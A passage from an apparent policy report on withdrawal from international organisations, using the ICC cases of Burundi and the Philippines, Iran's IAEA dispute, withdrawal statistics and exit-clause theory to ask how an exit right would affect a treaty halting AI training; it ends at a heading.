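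The judges authorised an investigation only in September 2021, two and a half years after the Philippines had left, which gave the government a better argument than Burundi had. It could argue that a preliminary examination was only a first look, so nothing had been under consideration in March 2019. In 2023, two of the five appeal judges accepted that the court had lost its jurisdiction, but the other three held that the government had not raised the question properly. Duterte's lawyers raised it again after his arrest, and in October 2025 a panel of judges ruled that a preliminary examination was enough. A clearer withdrawal clause would have avoided years of argument. An AI treaty could list the steps that count as opening a case, such as a written request for access to a data centre.

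Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport in March 2025, and the government sent him to The Hague. His trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity, according to AFP's *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte faces ICC trial over drug war killings* (2026) reports that the charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors call a sample. Estimates of drug war deaths during his presidency range from more than 6,000 (police) to 30,000 (human rights groups). Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses, and he faces life imprisonment if convicted. His lawyers say that Duterte, who is 81, is too frail to take a full part in his defence and that the killings don't amount to crimes against humanity.

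The Philippines' withdrawal from the ICC limited the case against Duterte. The charges cover killings from 2013, when he was mayor of Davao City, to March 2019, when the withdrawal took effect. HeadTopics' *Duterte Trial Opens at ICC for Crimes Against Humanity in Drug War* attributes the cut-off to the withdrawal. He remained president until 2022, so about three years of his presidency are outside the court's jurisdiction.

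Article 127 gave the court the right to try Duterte, but Manila handed him over only after a change of government. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had run for office alongside Duterte's daughter and then fallen out with the family. Marcos's government did not rejoin the court, and presented the arrest as compliance with a request from Interpol, the international police organisation. Burundi left under the same article, and its ruling party is still in power. So continuing liability seems to depend on a later government deciding to honour it. It might worry a leader who expects to lose office one day, but do little to worry a secure one.

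Article 127, the clause applied to the Philippines, covers what people did before the exit, but the main concern under a halt to AI training would be what a state might train afterwards. A similar clause would still help against a government that had trained secretly as a member and left just before inspectors caught it.

The United States, China and Russia, the states that matter most to an AI halt, have avoided this kind of liability by not joining the International Criminal Court. Cole (2026), in *'The Punisher' Duterte on trial*, reports that less than two weeks before the trial, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin jointly said that the court should not abuse its jurisdiction. The Trump administration has also sanctioned the court and its staff. These governments seem unlikely to accept a treaty under which their own officials could stand trial after their country withdrew.

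### Iran: a finding one day, an attack the next

The IAEA's dispute with Iran began with traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, concluded that Iran had failed to declare material or activities at three of them, and that the three had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). According to UN Geneva (2025), Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant and more production.

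Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. In November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had withdrawn its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. He also reported that on 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency (text published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*).

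The effect of the finding is very hard to separate from that of the strikes, because Iran had about a day to react to the vote before the bombing began. Only the enrichment announcement was clearly a response to the finding. The law looks much more like a response to the attacks. Parliament passed it the day after the bombing stopped, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour. Al-Manar's *نواب إيرانيون يطالبون بإدراج مشاريع الانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية*, a report by the television channel of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, lists the law's main conditions for resuming cooperation. Other states must respect Iran's sovereignty, its nuclear sites and scientists must be safe, and it must be free to enrich uranium. None of these conditions requires the board to withdraw its finding.

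A board resolution of November 2025 is a slightly clearer test. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution pressing Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, says the resolution prompted the cancellation. The timing supports her, although Araghchi had already said in October that the agreement was no longer relevant, because UN sanctions on Iran had just come back into force.

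Those sanctions returned through an unusual mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal. The Security Council had lifted them on the understanding that, if any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025. Iran, Russia and China deny that this was lawful, but they could not stop it. Drafters of an AI treaty should study this design because it deals with the problem that left North Korea's exit unpunished for 45 months, although it did not bring the inspectors back.

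Iran, China and Russia say that the attacks, and the threat of more, make normal inspections impossible. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access was "materially impossible". This is a reasonable point about the bombed sites, but it does not answer the original finding. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that the finding was about uranium traces that the agency had investigated for years before the war.

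Some Iranians blame the agency for the attacks. One member of parliament said that belonging to the NPT had opened the country to its enemies' influence, and that Grossi's visits had done great harm. The finding can hardly have caused the strikes, since Israel could not have planned a twelve-day campaign overnight, but it gave the attackers something to cite. An AI halt body would have the same problem. Its inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, and a government that feared an attack would not want them to list the sites.

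### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The IAEA board reported North Korea to the Security Council on the day it found it in breach. The duty to report has no deadline, though, and in June 2025 the board left the timing of its report on Iran for later. (It had done this to Iran once before, with a finding in September 2005 and a referral in February 2006.)

The board did not refer Iran until 9 September 2026. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by Britain, France, Germany and the United States, the board put off the referral at its meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The four governments say that members wanted to give Iran "additional time to choose a different path", but that Iran still did not cooperate. They also say that Iran let inspectors into no nuclear facilities in the three months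 before the referral.

Fear that Iran would leave the NPT may have been one reason for the delay, though the four governments don't mention it. Other reasons were that Iran and the United States were negotiating for some of this time and, from February 2026, were at war again. The case shows that a board can delay even a compulsory referral if the referral has no deadline.

The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Iran had warned two days earlier that it would retaliate, but in its first public reaction it called the resolution political and did not mention retaliation. The referral itself imposes no penalty, as IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes, and Russia and China can veto any Security Council measures that follow. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and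 then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Neither Russia nor China vetoed those measures. The agency had much the same power in both years, but in 2006 the great powers supported it.

In November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency still could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Before the strikes Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much is left, though the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are at one site. The only plant that inspectors have been able to visit with any regularity is the Russian-fuelled power station at Bushehr. (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) says that they have been to Iran only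 once since June 2025. That is probably the count for the latest reporting period, since the Arms Control Association describes periodic visits.)

### Ten bills and no notice

Iranian legislators have registered at least ten bills to leave the NPT. Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, says parliament will pass one quickly once the state decides, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. But on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had told the ministry of any decision to leave and that Iran was still a party (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*).

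Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has said that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if military action against it resumes, as Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reports. On that account, Iran is now using the threat of withdrawal more to deter the United States and Israel than to influence the IAEA's board, and the threat would remain even if the board withdrew all its resolutions.

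Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم* summarises an article in which Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues for staying in the treaty. He thinks the treaty has treated Iran unfairly, but he argues that if Iran left and began to build a weapon, it would give up legal and diplomatic protection and be more exposed to attack during the breakout time, before the weapon was ready. North Korea could get through that period partly because its artillery threatened Seoul and partly because nobody wanted a war with it. Iran has already been bombed twice while still in the treaty.

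Membership also places little burden on Iran at present. It has shut inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for over a year, and Russia and China still defend it as a member in good faith. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* reports that their joint statement with Iran in November cited the inspections at Bushehr as proof of Iran's commitment. They could not easily say that about a country that had left. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. It gave North Korea the same answer in 1993, with little effect in either case.

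### The four cases side by side

| Government | Finding or inquiry | Exit threat | Exit | Notice period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | League Assembly report, February 1933 | Cabinet decision before the vote | March 1935 | Two years | No sanctions; kept Manchuria and the islands, lost its Council seat |
| Burundi | ICC preliminary examination, April 2016 | None clear before the move to leave | October 2017 | One year | Investigation opened two days before exit; no trial |
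| Philippines | ICC preliminary examination, February 2018 | Duterte's remarks from 2016 | March 2019 | One year | Duterte on trial, but only for acts before the exit |
| Iran | IAEA finding, June 2025; referral, September 2026 | Bills in parliament and officials' warnings | None by late November 2026 | Three months, if it gives notice | UN sanctions restored; inspectors shut out of bombed sites; effect of the finding mixed up with two wars |

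In each of these cases the body went ahead despite the threat. But the table has no rows for bodies that backed down, so it would look much the same even if most threats worked.

The four cases also don't show how often governments leave after adverse findings, because they were chosen as cases in which a government left or considered leaving. Many governments have faced findings or inquiries and stayed. The ICC's prosecutor spent years examining events in Colombia and Nigeria, and neither country left the court. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Of these, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the NPT. Six cases are too few to predict much about the next one, particularly as the Romanian and Libyan governments had reported the breaches themselves.

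## What counts of withdrawals across international organisations show

Some researchers have tried to count every government withdrawal from an international organisation. Many of the withdrawals they list are obscure, such as the United States leaving the International Rubber Study Group in 2011.

### How researchers count exits

The main counts come from two political scientists, Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University in California. Their 2019 study of 493 organisations found about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They later extended the count back to 1914. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, their 2026 brief for the United Nations University, gives a total of 488 exits across 198 countries and 534 organisations. That total includes suspensions, in which the other members shut a state out, sometimes because it broke key commitments.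 Withdrawals alone come to 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen in recent years.

No office keeps a register of these exits, and each organisation announces them in its own way. The count therefore draws on news archives, with gaps filled from the organisations' own records. An exit from a small body could still be missing if no newspaper covered it.

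The count covers only international organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The NPT has no secretariat of its own, so the count excludes North Korea's withdrawal from it. It also excludes the American withdrawal from WHO, because Biden retracted the first notice and the second came after 2022, when the count ends.

The American plan of January 2026 to leave 66 international bodies sounds as if it would swamp these figures, but only a handful of the 66 meet the definition. The United States belongs to about 90 organisations that do. (One of the 66 is the United Nations University, which has no member states and so gives the United States nothing to leave.)

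In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted exits from treaties using the UN's published register. He was interested in *unilateral* exits, in which one state leaves while the others stay bound, not cases like the Warsaw Pact, whose members ended it together in 1991.

| Count | Period | Covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 study | Since 1945 | 493 organisations | About 200 withdrawals |
| Extended count | Since 1914 | 534 organisations | 488 exits, of which 387 are withdrawals |
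| Schmidt | 1945 to 2010 | 2,579 multilateral treaties | 1,430 withdrawals, of which 572 are unilateral |

Over the same period states deposited 74,255 ratifications of those treaties, so there were about 0.8 unilateral exits for every 100 ratifications. This low rate does not measure the chance that a state would leave an AI halt, because many of the treaties ask little of their members, and a state that ratified one in 2009 had hardly any time to leave it before the count ended. Schmidt's main analysis uses the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. Only nine of those treaties dealt with security, which is too few for statistics about the kind of treaty that an AI halt would be.

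### Why governments leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think governments mostly use withdrawal to bargain. A government that dislikes what an organisation is doing will usually try votes, money and diplomacy before it threatens to leave. It is more likely to leave if its preferences have moved away from those of the other members. It is also more likely to leave if its power is declining, because its bargaining position will get worse, while a rising state has reason to wait. If the same holds for an AI halt, a member whose lead is shrinking is more likely to leave, although the two researchers measured a state's overall power, not its position in one technology.

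Researchers disagree about whether nationalism drives withdrawals. In the 2019 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between the two in data from 1975 to 2014. They measured nationalism by the platforms of the parties in government and opposition. Choi, another political scientist, objected in 2022 that this is the wrong measure because a leader can be much more nationalist than his party's platform. Choi found that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawals. His example was Trump's 2020 announcement that the US would leave WHO.

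They replied that their theory was about states, and that leaders cannot leave organisations at will because notice periods and legislatures constrain them. Congress, for example, resolved that the president "shall not withdraw the United States from NATO". This is a fair defence of how they measured states, but it doesn't show that Choi is wrong about leaders. The question about leaders matters more for an AI halt, because the halt would depend on perhaps two governments, and we can learn little about who will be running those two from an average over nearly two hundred countries.

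Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report a finding more relevant to a halt body, that governments are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. They tested this in several ways and found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) found that organisations with more authority lose more members, but a later study found no relationship. If there is an effect, it is probably not large. However, hardly any of these organisations can order a great power to stop doing something it thinks vital, so the data don't cover a case like an AI halt.

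### The whaling moratorium

One organisation in the data, the International Whaling Commission, did order a halt. The commission, which sets limits on whaling, agreed in 1982 to a moratorium on commercial hunting that took effect in 1986. The moratorium was not a finding of wrongdoing, but it fell almost entirely on the few members that still hunted whales. By the 2019 count, the commission was one of the two organisations that had lost members most often since 1945.

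The commission had faced a smaller version of the same conflict in 1959, when Britain, Japan and the Netherlands threatened to leave over its quotas. It changed its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left but came back in 1962 after further reforms. The commission did not give way over the moratorium it adopted in 1982. Canada left that year, and Iceland left in 1992 but returned ten years later. Japan spent decades trying to have the moratorium lifted, then announced in 2018 that it would leave, and its departure released it from the ban.

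So the commission kept its members in 1959 largely by giving way, but after 1982 it kept the ban and lost some of them. Even so, Japan, the main opponent of the moratorium, stayed for 36 years after the vote, and the remaining members are more united against whaling than before. They could accept Japan's departure, however, because a Japanese whaling fleet does not threaten countries that have given up whaling.

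### Whether organisations survive

Most organisations outlive the departure of a member. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless another body replaced or absorbed it. By that definition, 136 died. About 13 percent of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organisation's death, and only 7 percent of deaths came after a withdrawal.

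They then used a survival model, which estimates how an event changes the chance that an organisation ends in a given year. They controlled for factors such as the organisation's size, region and purpose, and the world wars. Withdrawals in general made no significant difference, and neither did the number or share of members leaving. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had found that the risk rose with the share, so the finding on share evidently depends on choices about coding and dates.

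The published estimate implies that an organisation is about five times as likely to end in the year after a founding member announces its exit, but the margin of error runs from about 1.4 times to nearly 20. Organisations rarely end, and the data contain only 74 founder exits, so the result probably rests on a handful of organisations. Some of those were failing anyway. Founders left the Warsaw Pact because the Cold War was ending, and the pact ended for the same reason.

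Surprisingly, organisations did better after an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas offer several explanations. Sometimes the organisation reforms and the state returns, as happened with the United States and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, between 1983 and 2003. Sometimes the remaining members support the organisation. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget and cut its staff, but Britain and Germany stayed because of its reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. In other cases the state changes rather than the organisation, as when South Africa rejoined the Food and Agriculture Organization after apartheid ended.

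These stories are plausible, but the statistic behind them is weak. The model gives an enormous effect, and an effect that large usually means that no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. About 0.7 percent of organisations die in an ordinary year, so chance alone would produce fewer than one death in the year after the 100 exits by powerful states in the data. Tests over longer periods reportedly gave mostly similar results. The raw figures are easier to interpret. Powerful states left 51 organisations, of which 44 survived and five died. That is a lower death rate than among organisations in general, but it may only mean that powerful states tend to belong to sturdier organisations.

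The United States is the paper's main example. According to the paper, none of the twelve organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died. Its own account contradicts this, because one of the twelve was the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which ended in 1990.

The two results on important members have opposite implications for an AI halt. The United States and China would almost certainly be both founders and the most powerful members, so both results would apply if either left.

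The organisations that died are more informative than the averages. Of the five that died after a powerful state left, three dealt in commodities. One was the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced the ore for aluminium. Australia, which produced about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced its exit in 1991. Without Australia the association lacked money and market power, and its members dissolved it. A body that restrains production depends on having the main producers as members, while a health agency or a postal union depends much less on any particular state. An AI halt would likewise depend on the participation of the main AI producers.

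Survival is also a lenient test of whether an organisation works. The League of Nations formally lasted until April 1946, by which time it had fallen from 58 members to 23 and had failed to prevent a world war. A halt body could keep its secretariat and annual meeting for years after AI training had resumed.

### Whether others follow

According to the 2026 brief, most withdrawals are one-offs, but the exit of a powerful state makes others more likely to leave. Britain, for example, left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, including France and Denmark, which had promised extra money after the American exit. It is hard to say whether they left because Britain did or because they shared its complaints.

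A difficult exit can discourage other members from leaving. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, support for integration rose in other member states, whose voters had watched the process go badly. At WHO, only Argentina has so far followed the United States in giving notice.

Larger clusters of withdrawals tend to come at times of geopolitical upheaval. The Axis powers and friendly states withdrew in the late 1930s, and the Soviet bloc did so around 1950. A halt to AI training would probably come at a tense time too, so the long-run average of three or four exits a year may be too low a baseline.

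### Coming back

Many governments that leave an organisation later return. The share is 40 percent in the survival study, or 49 percent for economically powerful states, and about half in the 2026 brief. Organisations whose former members returned were more likely to survive, but that result is partly circular, since a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

The United States rejoined six of the twelve organisations on the list above, a median of 14 years after announcing its exit. Counted the same way, it took five years to return to the International Labour Organization, eight to Interpol, twenty to UNESCO and 52 to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. (The absences were somewhat shorter because of notice periods. The United States did not leave the International Labour Organization until 1977, two years after its announcement.) The United States left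 UNESCO again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time at the end of 2026. These returns are reassuring about the long-term health of international cooperation, but a member that left an AI halt, resumed training and came back 14 years later would have missed the period that mattered.

### What leaving costs

Schmidt directly measured one disadvantage of leaving a treaty. For each first exit from a treaty, he matched the treaty's other members with similar states that had never joined it. He then counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each group ratified before and after the exit. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. Over the seven years after the exit, the fellow members ratified 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties, while the outsiders did not change their behaviour.

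This suggests that states react more to being let down themselves than to a general reputation for unreliability. The effect was stronger when the exit attracted more attention, and exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. When France left NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces in 1966, its allies reacted angrily and tried to punish it, even though they had known the exit was coming.

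The effect is modest. By Schmidt's figures, a typical treaty has about 25 members, which would together have ratified 368 treaties with the departing state over seven years had it stayed. After its exit they ratified 339. The loss of 29 ratifications, most of them on minor subjects, would not hold back a government that believed its security depended on AI.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) also report, in *Exit from International Organizations*, that after a country leaves an organisation, political-risk firms are more likely to downgrade it and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The second penalty does not apply to the United States or China, which have permanent seats, so the damage from leaving is real but smallest for the members that matter most. An AI agreement therefore looks rather fragile in Finke's worst case, where the threat of damage to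 its reputation is the main thing holding a great power to the agreement.

### Threats that work

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate in their 2026 brief that about 90 percent of threats to withdraw are never carried out. That figure includes both threats that succeeded and threats that were ignored. They give no success rate in the brief, and call the conditions under which a threat brings change "quite nuanced". They also note that exit alone rarely produces deep reform.

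The clearest success among the cases cited is Trump's 2018 announcement that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge one another. He won lower costs for the United States, particularly compared with China, and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Another cited case is his threats against NATO that year, after which other members moved faster towards spending 2 percent of their national income on defence. The effect of those threats is less clear, because the members had already agreed on the target in 2014.

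Both disputes were about money, which members can divide in a compromise. A halt body that had found a secret training run would have less to offer the state responsible, unless it overlooked the run. Governments also have a reason not to threaten withdrawal too often, since other members stop believing a state that keeps threatening to leave and never does.

### Public support for leaving

A leader who threatens to leave an international organisation may be speaking mainly to voters. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports four survey experiments run in the United States during Trump's first term. In two of them, people chose between hypothetical candidates whose policies, including whether to leave an international organisation, varied at random. A promise to leave raised support among Republicans and lowered it among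 Democrats. In the other two, people read short descriptions of a withdrawal. Describing it as serving American national interests raised support, mainly among independents.

Even so, a large share of respondents preferred to stay in organisations described to them as flawed. The partisan split in opinion also does not match what presidents have done. Between 1945 and 2022, the United States withdrew seven times under Democratic presidents and six times under Republicans.

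Merely raising the possibility of withdrawal can reduce support for an agreement. In experiments described in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Americans and Argentines who read that their country might leave the Paris climate agreement supported it less than those who read that their country would probably stay. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found in *Angry Rhetoric* that aggressive language about leaving the World Trade Organization also lowered support for it, separately from the content of the argument.

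A president who wanted to leave an AI halt could thus create some of the public support for doing so. How much is uncertain, because most people know little about the World Trade Organization and have weak opinions of it, whereas they might hold firmer views about a treaty that had stopped the development of AI.

### What the counts miss

None of these datasets records how many exits followed an adverse finding, and Schmidt's source gives no reasons for leaving. Estimating how often findings drive members out would require a list of every adverse finding by every organisation and what the accused government did next, including cases where it stayed.

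The roughly 100 suspensions in the extended count are the nearest substitute, and they show that it can be hard to distinguish a state being forced out from one choosing to leave. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit the West African regional bloc after it had suspended them over military coups. South Africa left the Food and Agriculture Organization in the 1960s after other African members drafted resolutions to take away its vote. All four withdrawals were formally voluntary. A count limited to exits that followed formal findings would miss South Africa's, because it left before the organisation could act.

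The counts also leave out governments that, like Iran, stop cooperating without leaving. Schmidt acknowledges the same gap for treaties. He adds that the UN's register is more likely to include exits that followed the rules than those that broke them, so it tends to miss disputed departures like North Korea's.

Private threats are even harder to count. If a government quietly warns an organisation's chief that it will leave, and gets what it wants, there is no withdrawal or news story to count. Governments usually go public only after quieter methods fail, so the known threats probably involve the demands that were hardest to meet. Threats could therefore succeed much more often than a newspaper search would show.

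The most reassuring result in the data is that organisations with strong powers do not lose more members than others. This may be because governments tolerate enforcement, but the record would look the same if officials kept members by softening their findings whenever an important one seemed ready to leave.

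## How a right to leave changes what bodies find and what states do

The argument that boards soften findings to keep their members is based mainly on theory. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have worked on parts of it since 1970, mostly to explain why states join and leave treaties. They disagree about whether making it easy to leave strengthens or weakens an agreement.

### Leaving and complaining

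In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when managers know that the member might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) applied the idea to governments. Helfer cites the United States, which left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, used the loss of its money and support to press for changes, and then returned. Strong states can also use exit against weaker ones. When the World Trade Organization replaced an older trade agreement in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old one, which had given developing countries special benefits. They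 joined the new agreement, which developing countries had to accept as a single package.

Hirschman's worry about lost voice applies to a halt body too. If the government most alarmed by AI left because the body was too mild, the remaining members would be less likely to press for strict findings, and the body would probably become milder still.

### Why negotiators allow exit

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments don't know how a treaty will turn out, so a way to leave makes more of them willing to join and lets them promise more. But some members will later leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others will invest less in a treaty that their partners may quit. Very strict exit terms, though, can keep states from joining or lead members to cheat when the treaty becomes too burdensome.

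Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 treaties. As Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, 60 percent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The usual notice period was twelve or six months. The four months that Finke suggests for an AI agreement would be shorter than about seven in ten of the notice periods in the sample. Most of the treaties were between two states, so the figures may understate how common exit clauses are in larger agreements.

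There is less evidence that exit clauses attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) says "we know little" about how withdrawal terms affect decisions to join environmental treaties.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than the members would have done anyway. Members have a strong temptation to defect from a *deep* agreement, one that requires a large change in behaviour, so it needs strong enforcement. Helfer's insurance may persuade reluctant governments to sign a deep agreement, but on this argument it does not reduce their temptation to defect afterwards.

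An AI halt would require very large changes from the few states that train frontier models, so the objection seems right about them. It would require little of the many states that have no such training to stop. In their case, an exit clause would do little harm and might persuade them to join.

Helfer partly answers the objection by distinguishing two kinds of treaty. Easy exit is fairly safe in a trade agreement, which provides a *club good*, a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, so a state that leaves loses the lower tariffs. Easy exit is dangerous in a climate treaty, which provides a *public good*, a benefit that nobody can be denied, so a state that leaves still benefits from the restraint of those that stay.

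The safety that a halt provides is a public good. For public goods that depend on a small number of states, Helfer suggests requiring all of them to ratify before the treaty takes effect and then barring exit. The five states around the Caspian Sea took this approach in their 2003 convention on marine pollution, and the drafters deleted an exit clause that had appeared in an early version.

A bar on exit may not hold, however. Helfer lists several states that left organisations whose rules gave them no right to leave, including Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. These states came back within a few years and accepted the polite fiction that they had only stopped taking part for a while. That approach would not suit an AI halt body, which cannot wait years for a state to return.

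### Insurance for states that can be outvoted

*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, explains exit clauses by voting power. It models an organisation as two groups: a core, which has the votes to change policy, and a weak group, which can be outvoted. Each group starts with some benefit from membership. The core can then adopt a policy that raises its own benefit by x and lowers the weak group's by x. If the weak group can leave freely, it will do so once x exceeds its initial benefit, so the core doesn't raise x beyond that.

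In this model nobody needs to threaten to leave, because the core knows the limit and stays within it. The paper therefore cautions that an exit clause may have an effect even if nobody uses it. This fits the record of organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, where exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity, which already gives every member a veto. However, this correlation doesn't show that the core actually held back.

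In this model, even a rich and heavily armed state is "weak" if its preferences differ from those of the majority and it has no veto. The United States and China could both be in that position in a halt body that adopted findings by majority vote. Each would probably insist on either a veto or a right to leave. A right to leave is better for the body, because a veto would let a state block any finding against itself, but it brings in the restraint that the paper describes.

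The paper is about policies, so applying it to findings of fact is an inference. A body that only reported what its inspectors saw would have nothing to bargain over, but a board of governments that votes on whether to accuse a member looks much like the core.

### When a state leaves

A small model makes these arguments easier to compare. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

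Suppose a halt body orders a member to stop training. Let G be what the state gains by leaving and carrying on instead of obeying. Let p be the chance, as the state sees it, that other states respond, S the harm they would do, and M the value of membership. The state leaves if

G > pS + M

With G = 50, S = 80 and M = 10, the state leaves if it thinks the probability of a response, p, is below 0.5, and stays if it thinks p is higher.

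The point that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made about deep agreements applies here. If G doubles to 100 while p stays at 0.5, S has to rise from 80 to 180 to keep the state in. S more than doubles because the value of membership has not grown.

Helfer's legal points mostly concern p and S. A state that leaves by the rules has not broken the treaty, so the others cannot use its penalties against that state. They may also be reluctant to punish it in other ways, because they want to keep their own right to leave. A generous exit clause can therefore bring in more states while making a response to any departure less likely. Helfer's distinction between club goods and public goods concerns M. If a halt gives its members only safety, M is close to zero, since a state that leaves still benefits while the others keep to the halt. M would be higher if members also got inspectors' reports on their rivals,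 a share in joint research and a vote on when the halt ends.

### When a body speaks

The body has its own calculation. Let h be the value of a finding that the target obeys, l the loss if the target leaves, q the chance that it leaves, and r the cost of staying silent, such as lost credibility with the other members. Assume for now that the target either obeys or leaves. A finding is then worth (1 − q)h − ql on average, and silence is worth −r. So the body makes the finding if

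q < (h + r) / (h + l)

With h = 10, l = 30 and r = 0, the limit is 0.25, so a one-in-four risk of losing the member is enough to keep the body silent, even though it is sure that the member broke the rules. With r = 6, the limit rises to 0.4.

The body doesn't know what the target expects the others to do. Suppose it thinks all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Then the chance that the target leaves is 0.5, which is above both limits, so the body prefers silence to the full finding.

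It has other choices, though. It could ask for less, for instance by demanding an explanation instead of access, or by finding that a report was late instead of false. Suppose that a demand for a given share of the full amount costs the state the same share of G and gives the body the same share of h. Suppose also that the cost of silence shrinks as the body says more. With r = 6, the choices look like this:

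| Share of the full demand | Chance that the target leaves | Average value to the body |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | −10.0 |
| Half | 0.19 | −4.6 |
| A fifth | 0 | −2.8 |
| None | 0 | −6.0 |

The body does best by asking for a fifth. The state then loses 10 by obeying, exactly what membership is worth to it, so it has no reason to leave even if it expects no response to leaving. The state has made no threat, and an outside observer would see a modest finding, a compliant member and no exit.

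That result depends on the numbers. If losing the member costs the body only 5, the full finding is worth 2.5 and is the best choice. The whaling commission was in a similar position, since its remaining members could keep their ban without Japan. If the harm from a response doubles to 160, the chance that the target leaves over the full finding falls to 0.25, and the full finding is again the best choice, with a value of 0. If membership is worth 30 instead of 10, the body can ask for three fifths of the full demand without risk.

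An international body is under the most pressure to soften its findings about a member when that member is hard to replace, gains little from belonging and expects no punishment for leaving. In an AI halt, the United States and China would both be hard to replace, and the treaty's terms would affect how much they gained from belonging and what punishment they expected for leaving.

A body can also soften by delaying or by not looking. The IAEA board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until September 2026. In December 1992, Blix asked North Korea for an informal visit before he demanded a special inspection. Both decisions have other explanations. Not looking is probably the hardest kind of softening to detect, because an inspectorate that never asks about a suspicious data centre has no evidence to suppress.

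### North Korea and WHO in the model

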